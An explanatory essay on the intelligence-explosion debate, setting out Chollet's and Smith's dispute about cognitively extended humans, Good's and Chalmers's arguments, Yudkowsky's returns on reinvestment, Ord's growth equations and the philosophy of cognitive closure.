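# The intelligence explosion and cognitive extension: could AI think what humans with tools cannot?

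## The dispute in brief and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, with each generation better able to make the next, until machines far exceed humans. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. One objection starts from the fact that people do not think with their brains alone. They write things down, run software, ask colleagues and use what earlier generations left in libraries, none of which dogs do. If people can keep adding to what they think with, perhaps no machine could ever be as far above people as people are above dogs. In 2026 François Chollet and Noah Smith took opposite sides on that point.

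In a series of tweets in March, Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring what AI systems can do, argued that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that these advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Chollet connected this to a conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound, which smart people have not quite reached.

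Smith, who writes about economics, replied in a post on the blog Noahpinion that some patterns in the world, which Smith calls "cloud laws", may be too diffuse for one person to grasp or to explain to another. A group can pool only what its members manage to explain, so adding people and notebooks would not let it find such a pattern, whereas an AI could work on the whole pattern at once. Both positions are conjectures, and Smith told a commenter that "this whole post is speculative".

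### Explosion, superintelligence and working memory

Believers and skeptics at least agree on what an intelligence explosion would be. In 2017 Chollet, who rejected the prospect, described it as a process that begins when someone builds a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. The seed AI designs better AIs, which design better ones in turn, and they soon surpass human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had coined "seed AI" in 1998. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepted the description as more or less what he had meant, but argued against Chollet's reasons for dismissing the prospect.

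Such a process would end in a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all domains" rules out a chess program. "Human performance" is less clear, and much of the dispute can come from reading it in different ways. A pocket calculator far exceeds an unaided human at long division, but not a human who is using one. Chollet's objection is, in effect, that the comparison should be with the extended human, meaning a person together with the tools, records and colleagues they think with.

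Smith takes Chollet's extended human to mean groups of people with the computing tools that existed before AI. The comparison needs some limit of that kind. If the extended human is also allowed to use the AI they are being compared with, it is no longer obvious what is being compared.

Working memory is the few items a mind can hold and manipulate at one moment. It differs from memory in the everyday sense, which is vast. The neuroscientists Miller and Buschman (2015), in *Working Memory Capacity*, contrast the lifetime of experiences a brain can store with the few thoughts it can process at once, and suggest that the limit comes from the brain rhythms through which neurons coordinate. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. (Many writers still use an older figure of about seven.)

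Multiplying 47 by 86 without paper shows the limit on working memory. One way is to take 47 times 80, which is 3,760, then 47 times 6, which is 282, and add the two to get 4,042. The arithmetic is easy, but many people forget the 3,760 while working out the 282. Writing down the 3,760 prevents this without enlarging their working memory. It works because they don't need the first product to calculate the second, only to do the final addition.

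Chollet and Smith disagree about whether all hard thinking can be broken into steps in this way. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog reply to Chollet, Alex Towell objects that a person can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but must still work out how they affect one another a handful at a time. On this view, a notebook adds storage but doesn't increase the number of variables a person can consider at once. If Towell is right, the pencil-and-paper example makes humans with tools look more capable than they are, because long multiplication is just the kind of task that extra storage makes manageable.

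### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

Cognitive extension is the use of things outside the brain, such as notes, software or other people, to do part of one's thinking. As a practical test, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, suggest checking whether the benefit disappears when the tool is taken away, as it does with a notebook. A drug that sharpens attention does not count because it acts on the brain, and neither does a memorized rule of thumb. Having a program translate a whole novel does not count either, because the person has handed over the job and is no longer thinking with the tool. The paper covers only individuals using tools, not the abilities of groups. The dispute between Chollet and Smith requires a broader definition that includes colleagues and institutions, because Smith's reply is largely about what groups cannot do.

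Philosophers have gone further and asked whether some tools are literally part of the mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some are. One of its examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the slots below. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their imagination, and not just to place a shape they have already judged.

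Clark and Chalmers next imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems as good a case of thinking as ordinary mental rotation. But the implant and the button do the same thing, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it. Clark and Chalmers draw a rule from such cases, which philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does something that people would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head.

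The best-known application concerns two people, Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

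Few notebooks would meet the conditions that Otto's does. He rarely acts without consulting it, finds what he needs in it easily, and automatically trusts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. They allow that another person, such as a spouse or a collaborator, could play the notebook's role, given enough trust, reliance and ease of access.

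All of this remains controversial. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a calculator can be part of someone's processing from the claim that Otto's beliefs lie outside his brain, and finds the second more contentious. The dispute about AI does not depend on the Otto case. In *4E Cognition* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2026), Newen and Gallagher distinguish "extended" cognition, in which a tool is part of the thinking, from "embedded" cognition, in which the thinking depends causally on the tool. They compare a tool in extended cognition to a car's motor, without which it would not be a car, and a tool in embedded cognition to fuel, which the car needs in order to move.

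Chollet's argument requires only that tools add to what people can do. This is weaker than Clark and Chalmers's claim that tools can be part of the mind, and someone who thinks they have mistaken a cause of thinking for a part of it can still accept it. The weaker claim also covers libraries and the internet, which are among the main reasons for thinking that people with tools can go so far. Clark and Chalmers think the internet would probably fail their conditions for most users, and a research library would presumably fail them too, since nobody has consciously accepted its contents.

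Even if the stronger claim is true, it would not settle much about AI. Clark and Chalmers concede that Inga probably has a high-bandwidth link to her memory while Otto's link to his notebook is poor by comparison, but reply that a poor link does not stop something from being a belief. That seems right about beliefs. But the quality of the link could decide a comparison of what extended humans and machines can work out, and calling the notebook part of Otto's mind does not improve the link. Otto's notebook also gives him only what Inga already has. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that the parity argument fails for a tool that gives people an ability no brain could supply, because there is no inner process to compare it with. They think such tools exist, and that other arguments can show them to be extensions of the mind. These are the tools an extended human would most need to compete with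 a superintelligence.

### The gap question and the explosion question

Two questions in this debate are easy to confuse. The gap question is whether an AI could think something that an extended human could not. The explosion question is whether such a gap, or any other strength of AI, would start the process in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Speed complicates the gap question, since an AI that does in a day what would take people a century is far ahead in practice, even if people could eventually do the same work. It is clearer to treat a lead in speed separately from a lead in what can be thought at all.

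There could be a gap without an explosion. Suppose an AI can predict how a turbulent plasma will behave by tracking ten thousand quantities that all affect one another, and no team of physicists could do the same with any amount of paper and pre-AI software. Suppose also that each improvement to the AI doubles its ability to do AI research, but each new improvement takes three times as much work to find as the last. If the first improvement takes twelve months, the second takes eighteen and the third twenty-seven. The AI keeps improving and can still think what people cannot, but its progress slows.

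Changing both suppositions gives an explosion without a gap in what can be thought. A good research team could have had each of this AI's thoughts, and could follow each one once it was written out. But the AI runs in a million copies that work day and night on AI research. Each improvement again doubles its research ability, and this time the next improvement takes no more work than the last. The intervals between improvements therefore shrink from twelve months to six and then to three, and on paper an unlimited number of improvements fits into two years. In reality something would run out first, perhaps chips or electricity. Before that happened, the machines could far exceed humans in the speed and quantity of their work in virtually every domain, and so count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, even though patient people could still retrace any single step.

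Smith's post contains part of each case. The cloud laws, if they exist, would be a gap. He also stresses that anyone who builds more data centers can run more AI agents in parallel, and says this benefit has very little to do with whether a single AI outperforms a single human. But he doesn't forecast an explosion from either. He expects people to control far more machinery than before, thinks a scientific renaissance is possible, and allows that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Chollet doubts both the gap and the explosion. So the two can disagree about tools while largely agreeing about whether an explosion is coming.

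The columnist Gautam Mukunda is also impressed by AI's results but unpersuaded by the forecast. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion that the best mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Mukunda nevertheless argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more, which is a reason to expect each improvement to take more effort than the last.

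The Navier–Stokes result bears on the gap question because the mathematicians who worked on the problem were extended humans. They had paper, journals and one another throughout, and computers for most of the period. The result shows that the AI found a proof before they did. It is harder to say whether people with their older tools would eventually have found one, and a proof that they can check and follow afterwards is weak evidence that the AI can think what they cannot.

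## How the intelligence explosion has been formulated

The question of an intelligence explosion is much older than the dispute about tools, and begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and would not guess what principles they might use. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, though Vernor Vinge's *Technological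 Singularity* includes it.

Good's definition guarantees only the first step. If people built the machine, and it designs better machines than any person can, then it can design one better than itself. But the second machine might be a better chess player and physicist than the first and only a slightly better designer of machines, in which case the third might hardly differ from the second.

The definition also compares the machine with "any man", which most naturally means one person. But large teams design modern processors, using software to check what nobody could check by hand. A machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still do worse than such a team, so Good's first step is secure only if the machine outperforms people working together with their tools.

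### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote *The Extended Mind* with Andy Clark, turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

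1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop.

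Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. People would find that it had evolved on their own planet however unlikely that was, since planets without intelligence have no observers.

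For premise 2, Chalmers relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not yield geniuses. Emulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Machine learning seems extendible, because if a learning algorithm produced a human-level AI, somebody would probably soon improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise needs only a small improvement, enough to get from human level to somewhat above it.

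Chalmers also mentions a route to AI+ that starts with people, in which a brain might be surrounded with tools so sophisticated that the extended mind far exceeds the brain alone. He expects the biological part to become a bottleneck before long. Because he fixes the human baseline at current standards and counts technologically extended minds as artificial, a person with good enough future tools would be an AI+. The argument for an explosion still works under these definitions, but they put some extended humans on the machine side of the comparison. An AI+ of this sort therefore can't show whether there is a gap between machines and humans with tools.

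Premise 3 is Good's idea, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every AI in the series creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. If δ is a 10 percent increase over the previous AI, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches superintelligence within 49 generations.

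The argument depends on the assumption that each AI can make such a successor. Chalmers bases this assumption on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is right, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can design a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its maker could design.

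Chalmers describes how this could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting from a human level of 1, the machines have intelligences of 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, and the series approaches a limit of about 1.21. Every machine in this endless series is more intelligent than its maker, but none is even a quarter more intelligent than the human who started it. The induction fails at the second generation because no machine after AI₁ exceeds its maker by the full δ.

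Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. Suppose the first gain in intelligence is 10 percent, and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. Intelligence would eventually pass every level, but it would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times human intelligence. Shrinking gains therefore do not prove that machines stay below some limit, though they can easily make growth so slow that it makes no practical difference whether a limit exists.

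The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller gains can converge. Chalmers replied that the definitions already require each gain to be at least δ. The reply is correct and the induction is valid, but this leaves open whether the successors that the induction requires will exist.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their difference in intelligence is small compared with the range of possible minds, yet Turing helped create the computer, while most people design nothing of the kind. This suggests that a small advantage in intelligence can produce a large advantage in design at least once, but it is much weaker evidence that the advantage would persist through 49 generations.

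A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley suggested a parody of the argument. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers thinks the likely flaws are that nobody knows how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. The pupils' brains may impose limits that no teaching can remove. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can answer that an AI, unlike a teacher, may redesign the system that does the learning. That seems to be the important difference between the two arguments, but it does not show how large the gains from redesign would be.

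### Faster machines and smarter machines

Chalmers assumes that speeding up a mind, with no other change, does not make it more intelligent. He therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that AI researchers of human ability then take over. After two years they run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. If nothing intervened, their speed would become infinite four years after they took over, although they would be no more intelligent than when they started.

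In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If engineers speed up the programs and their surroundings together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders soon find the activity too fast to follow. For a while they can record it and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind.

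If only the inhabitants speed up, however, they have more time to think between observations. This should improve their decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information. Engineers could instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. No individual would become smarter, but the society might, as an ant colony seems smarter than an ant. Hutter doubts that adding inhabitants would make a society smarter without limit, and sees no clear relation between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent it is.

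Hutter argues that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already near it, outsiders who watched the slow-motion recording could understand what was going on. The explosion would then be in speed only, with no gap between what AI and humans can think. Hutter doubts that humans are so near the limit. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and sees no good reason for the scale to end at humans.

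Hutter concedes that the line between speed and intelligence is not sharp, because many algorithms give better answers with more computing power. Speed may also be enough for most practical purposes. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He would place it at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours.

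### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers asks whether each machine can improve on its maker by a fixed proportion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks more generally how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. These returns are the further improvement an AI gains by using its present ability to improve AI. It might write better algorithms, design faster chips or earn money to rent more computers, and each of these adds to the ability it can use in the next round.

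Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

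The neutron count doubled so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, released as fragments of the split atoms decayed further. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died down. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

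Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He uses k to sort the positions people take:

- **k below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last, so w units of work yield only about log(w) units of improvement. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Adding that to the work and trying again raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
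- **k slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains and grows roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up as AI does more of the work, but no single AI dominates. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **k far above 1 with fast reinvestment, an "intelligence explosion".** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, becomes better at both, and repeats the process without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

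Yudkowsky expects the explosion, mainly because of what he infers from human evolution. But the categories are useful to someone who expects a fizzle, because they identify the quantity that the two sides disagree about. They also explain why Yudkowsky cares so much about delay. If an AI can reinvest every hour, an investment that multiplies its ability by 1.001 in an hour will multiply it by more than 6,000 in a year, which is far better than an investment that takes a year to multiply it by 100.

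Yudkowsky describes Good's ultraintelligent machine as sufficient to start an explosion but far more than necessary. Evolution produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper, so designing a mind does not require surpassing humans at everything. An AI that was an excellent computer scientist but a poor negotiator could still build a better AI. Yudkowsky's upper bound on what is needed is an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. He reasons that if such an AI could not improve on itself, human researchers could not improve on it either. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that the explosion would start well below that level.

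### The growth equation

Recent models often express the feedback in a single equation, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With I for the intelligence of the AI, it is

dI/dt = c × Iᵖ

The left side is the rate at which intelligence rises. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent p determines how much the rate increases when I does. If I doubles, the rate rises by about 41 percent when p is 0.5, doubles when p is 1, and quadruples when p is 2.

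If I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1, all three processes begin at the same rate and stay close together for some time.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

When p is 1, the solution is I = e^(0.1t), so intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 units of time. When p is 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)². Intelligence still rises without limit, and by more in each unit of time, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

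When p is 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units. The curve therefore approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at time 10. Any p above 1 produces an asymptote, but it comes later when p is close to 1. With p = 1.1, it comes at time 100.

The two imaginary AIs in the previous section fit the same equation. The one whose improvements took twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months has a p of about 0.4, and the one whose improvements took twelve, six and three months has a p of 2.

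Hardly anyone believes a real quantity of this kind would become infinite. Ord treats the asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before that time. The equation may still describe a long stretch of growth well, just as exponential growth can describe a population until it runs out of food.

How soon machines become superintelligent depends on c as well as the exponent. With c = 0.1, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting value at time 9.9 when p is 2, at about 46 when p is 1, and at 180 when p is 0.5. But with p = 0.5 and c = 2, it gets there at time 9, sooner than in any of those cases, even though growth has an asymptote when p is 2 and none when p is 0.5.

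Even fairly cautious economic assumptions can give values of p above 1. In a 1995 model by Charles Jones, the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers, raised to a power λ, and on the existing stock of ideas, raised to the power 1 − β. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the stock of ideas grows more slowly than exponentially, because its exponent is below 1.

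If AIs do the research and their ideas make them more efficient, the same computers can run more AI researchers. Ord shows that the exponent p then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, p is 1.2. Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question. Even if it is, the model describes growth in the amount of research labor, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" because no AI in the model has to become more intelligent.

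### Why an asymptote is hard to reach

In the equation above, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord argues that this is partly because the equation uses a power of I. Another possible formula for the rate of growth is c × I × log(I), which might apply if I were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as that number rose, because they could use one another's results.

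With c = 0.1, natural logarithms and a starting value of 2, I reaches about 6.6 at time 10, 168 at time 20 and 1.1 million at time 30. I grows faster than any exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last, but I remains finite at every time.

Ord tests for an asymptote by adding up the time I would take to grow without limit. Each small increase in I takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by the rate of growth at that point. If the total time is finite, there is an asymptote. The total is finite when the rate of growth is I² and infinite when it is I × log(I), but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes it finite. Only a narrow range of formulas therefore gives faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote, and Ord says that this result, taken alone, would be little more than a footnote.

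The range becomes much wider once the growth model includes delay. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in intelligence took effect immediately. In practice, somebody has to have an idea, test it, train a new AI model and deploy it before that model can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose that each generation adds I² to I and takes a year. Starting from 1, successive generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this process, with c = 1, would have an asymptote at the end of the first year. The version with generations has no asymptote, because any number of years contains only finitely many generations, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

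For an asymptote, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and intelligence must eventually pass every level. Ord proves that these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient, and that exceeding one does not make up for missing the other. Halving the generation time each round meets the first condition, because a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to 1. Generation times of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

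In one of his examples, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, and each generation multiplies I by 2 to the power of I. Growth is extremely fast but has no asymptote. In another, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to I. There is an asymptote in this case, even though each gain is smaller than the last, because the generation times shrink fast enough. The same is true of Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one.

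Real generation times probably have a minimum. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades, while improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI might revise the software around a model in seconds, but those revisions should soon stop helping if the model doesn't change. Ord therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote to be the usual form of an extreme explosion.

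In one plausible course, human researchers first produce exponential progress. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much steeper rate, until it approaches some limit and levels off.

An intelligence explosion could still be fast and dangerous. The process that added I² went from 1 to more than three million in five generations, so an asymptote would have made little practical difference. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosive curve, would produce a decade of progress every year.

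Ord's results make an explosion harder to recognize from data. If an AI's measured ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the economists' equation would suggest an approaching asymptote, but that pattern would not produce one even if it continued indefinitely. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the formula. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

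### Intelligence as a number

All these formulations assume that we can rank machines and people by intelligence. Most also need a numerical scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He replies that the scale must agree well enough with ordinary judgments about intelligence, but many different scales could meet that requirement.

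Chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. Programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, which corresponds to p = 0. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, which corresponds to p = 1.

An asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two cannot create or remove the asymptote. Other changes of scale can, as in Hutter's example of a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and then stops. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the program's intelligence goes to infinity on the date it reaches perfect play, although it plays exactly the same chess.

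Chalmers offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability, such as programming in his example, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability. If that ability explodes, other abilities will rise too, to the extent that they are correlated with it. This version doesn't require a single scale for all thinking, but programming ability must still be measurable, and the correlation between programming and other abilities is a separate assumption. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with programming ability than that the ability to be happy would.

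## The case that tools free human thought from the brain's limits

Chalmers's comparison of people to mice suggests that people could no more learn what a superintelligence knows than a mouse could learn arithmetic. Several philosophers think that some truths are already beyond human understanding in the same way. Much of the case that tools can free human thought from the brain's limits began as a reply to these philosophers.

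### Cognitive closure

Cognitive closure is the claim that a given kind of mind can never grasp certain truths. A dog, for example, can never learn what an electron is. Jerry Fodor, Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn have each argued that humans have similar limits, and critics call all three "new mysterians".

The claim that some problems are closed to the human mind is stronger than it may sound. The philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions for closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe what is beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because no other creature in our place could observe it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, and not just because people run out of time, money or interest. Third, it must be complete, so that people cannot reach a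 true theory of the matter at all. A problem that would take people a million years to solve is therefore not closed to them. So even if no problem is closed to people, machines could still be far ahead of them.

Fodor argued that anything that learns must have some mental structure built in, since a brick has none and learns nothing. Any such structure restricts the beliefs a mind can form, so he concluded that there must be thoughts people are not equipped to think. He applied this argument to every mind, so it would presumably cover an AI as well.

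Chomsky compares science to language. In his theory, children learn their first language easily because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be, and they could not learn a grammar the same way if it broke those constraints. He proposes that people also have an inborn "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories available to them and puts others out of reach. He calls questions within the faculty's reach problems and questions beyond it mysteries. Heredity was a problem in this sense even before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Chomsky doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

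McGinn names some mysteries, including free will, the self, and how a brain produces consciousness. He conjectures that people understand things by splitting them into elements and finding the laws by which they combine, as geometry does with lines and planes, or linguistics with words and grammar. He says conscious experience is not built from brain parts in this way. In his view, a natural explanation exists, but human minds are the wrong kind to find it. McGinn's version comes closest to the dispute about AI, because he identifies a human way of thinking and says that some truths don't fit it.

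### Constraints without closure

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that biology constrains what people can think but denies that closure follows. He first distinguishes a way of representing something from the thing represented. One creature might locate points in a square by coordinates, while another zooms in through frames that each divide into smaller frames. If every frame splits into four, ten splits narrow a point down to about a thousandth of the square's width, which is about as precise as coordinates with three decimal places. Even if the second creature can't think in coordinates, it can locate any point in the square as precisely as it likes.

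This invalidates Fodor's inference, since a mind limited to certain ways of thinking might still be able to think about everything. It doesn't show that humans can think about everything, and Vlerick doesn't say so.

Two representations can also give access to the same facts but differ greatly in usefulness. Coordinates give the distance between two points directly, by Pythagoras's theorem. With frames, two points on either side of the central line can be next to each other but share no frame smaller than the whole square, so the second creature has to do more work to find the distance. An AI could have this sort of advantage over people without access to any facts that they lack.

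Vlerick's second point is that judging what people can know by their unaided brains is as mistaken as judging how much a crane can lift by its operator's muscles. McGinn once illustrated human limits by saying that people cannot fly, and Vlerick answers that they fly in airplanes. Tools and other people can also substitute for a missing sense. A color-blind man can learn which objects are red by asking his wife, and a chemist can identify acids with litmus paper.

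McGinn could reply that tools add only processing power, while solving the mind–body problem requires a different kind of thought. Vlerick thinks tools change the kind of thought too. Kant, as Vlerick reads him, held that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. If this had been a fixed limit, relativity would have been unthinkable. Einstein got past it with mathematics and evidence that other people had supplied.

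### Having a theory and grasping it

A person can know that a theory is true and use it correctly without finding it intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of overlooking this. They call the inability to reach a true theory representational closure, and the inability to grasp it intuitively psychological closure.

Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but we can still count its corners and edges. Each corner has four coordinates, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone who can follow this has accurate knowledge of an object they can't picture. Conversely, medieval astronomers had a good grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes around the earth, but the system was false.

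McGinn's evidence for closure is largely the bewilderment people feel when they try to see how the brain could produce experience. According to Vlerick and Boudry, this shows at most that people would find the true theory of consciousness unsatisfying if they had it, not that scientists can't find it.

The distinction makes the gap between people and AI harder to judge. Suppose an AI gave physicists a theory that they could use and test but never grasp. Vlerick and Boudry would say that the physicists had access to that part of the world. But they require more than correct output for understanding in the representational sense. It takes a connected web of accurate beliefs about the subject, in a medium people can read. A file of ten billion numbers that always predicted the weather correctly would not be enough.

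### Scaffolded brains and soft limits

In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis make a broader version of the argument by comparing thinking with perception. Nobody can see ultraviolet light unaided, but instruments convert it into something people can see, so whether people are "closed" to it depends on whether the instruments count. They make the same point about brains "scaffolded" by writing, mathematics, computers and other people. No scientist could model the climate in their head. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

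Smith's objection to Chollet applies to this last example, since a community can share only what its members can explain to one another. The physicists who found the Higgs boson could divide the work into parts that specialists understood. The example shows that a group can understand more than any one member when the work can be divided this way.

Boudry and colleagues emphasize above all that these devices can be combined. Scientists can collect data with a telescope, find a pattern in it with statistics run on a computer, and have a second team check the work. Ten devices can form 1,023 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. Most would be useless, but nobody can examine them all, let alone those that include devices not yet invented. So anyone who says that people will never solve a problem would have to show that no possible combination, present or future, could help.

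They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and so would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

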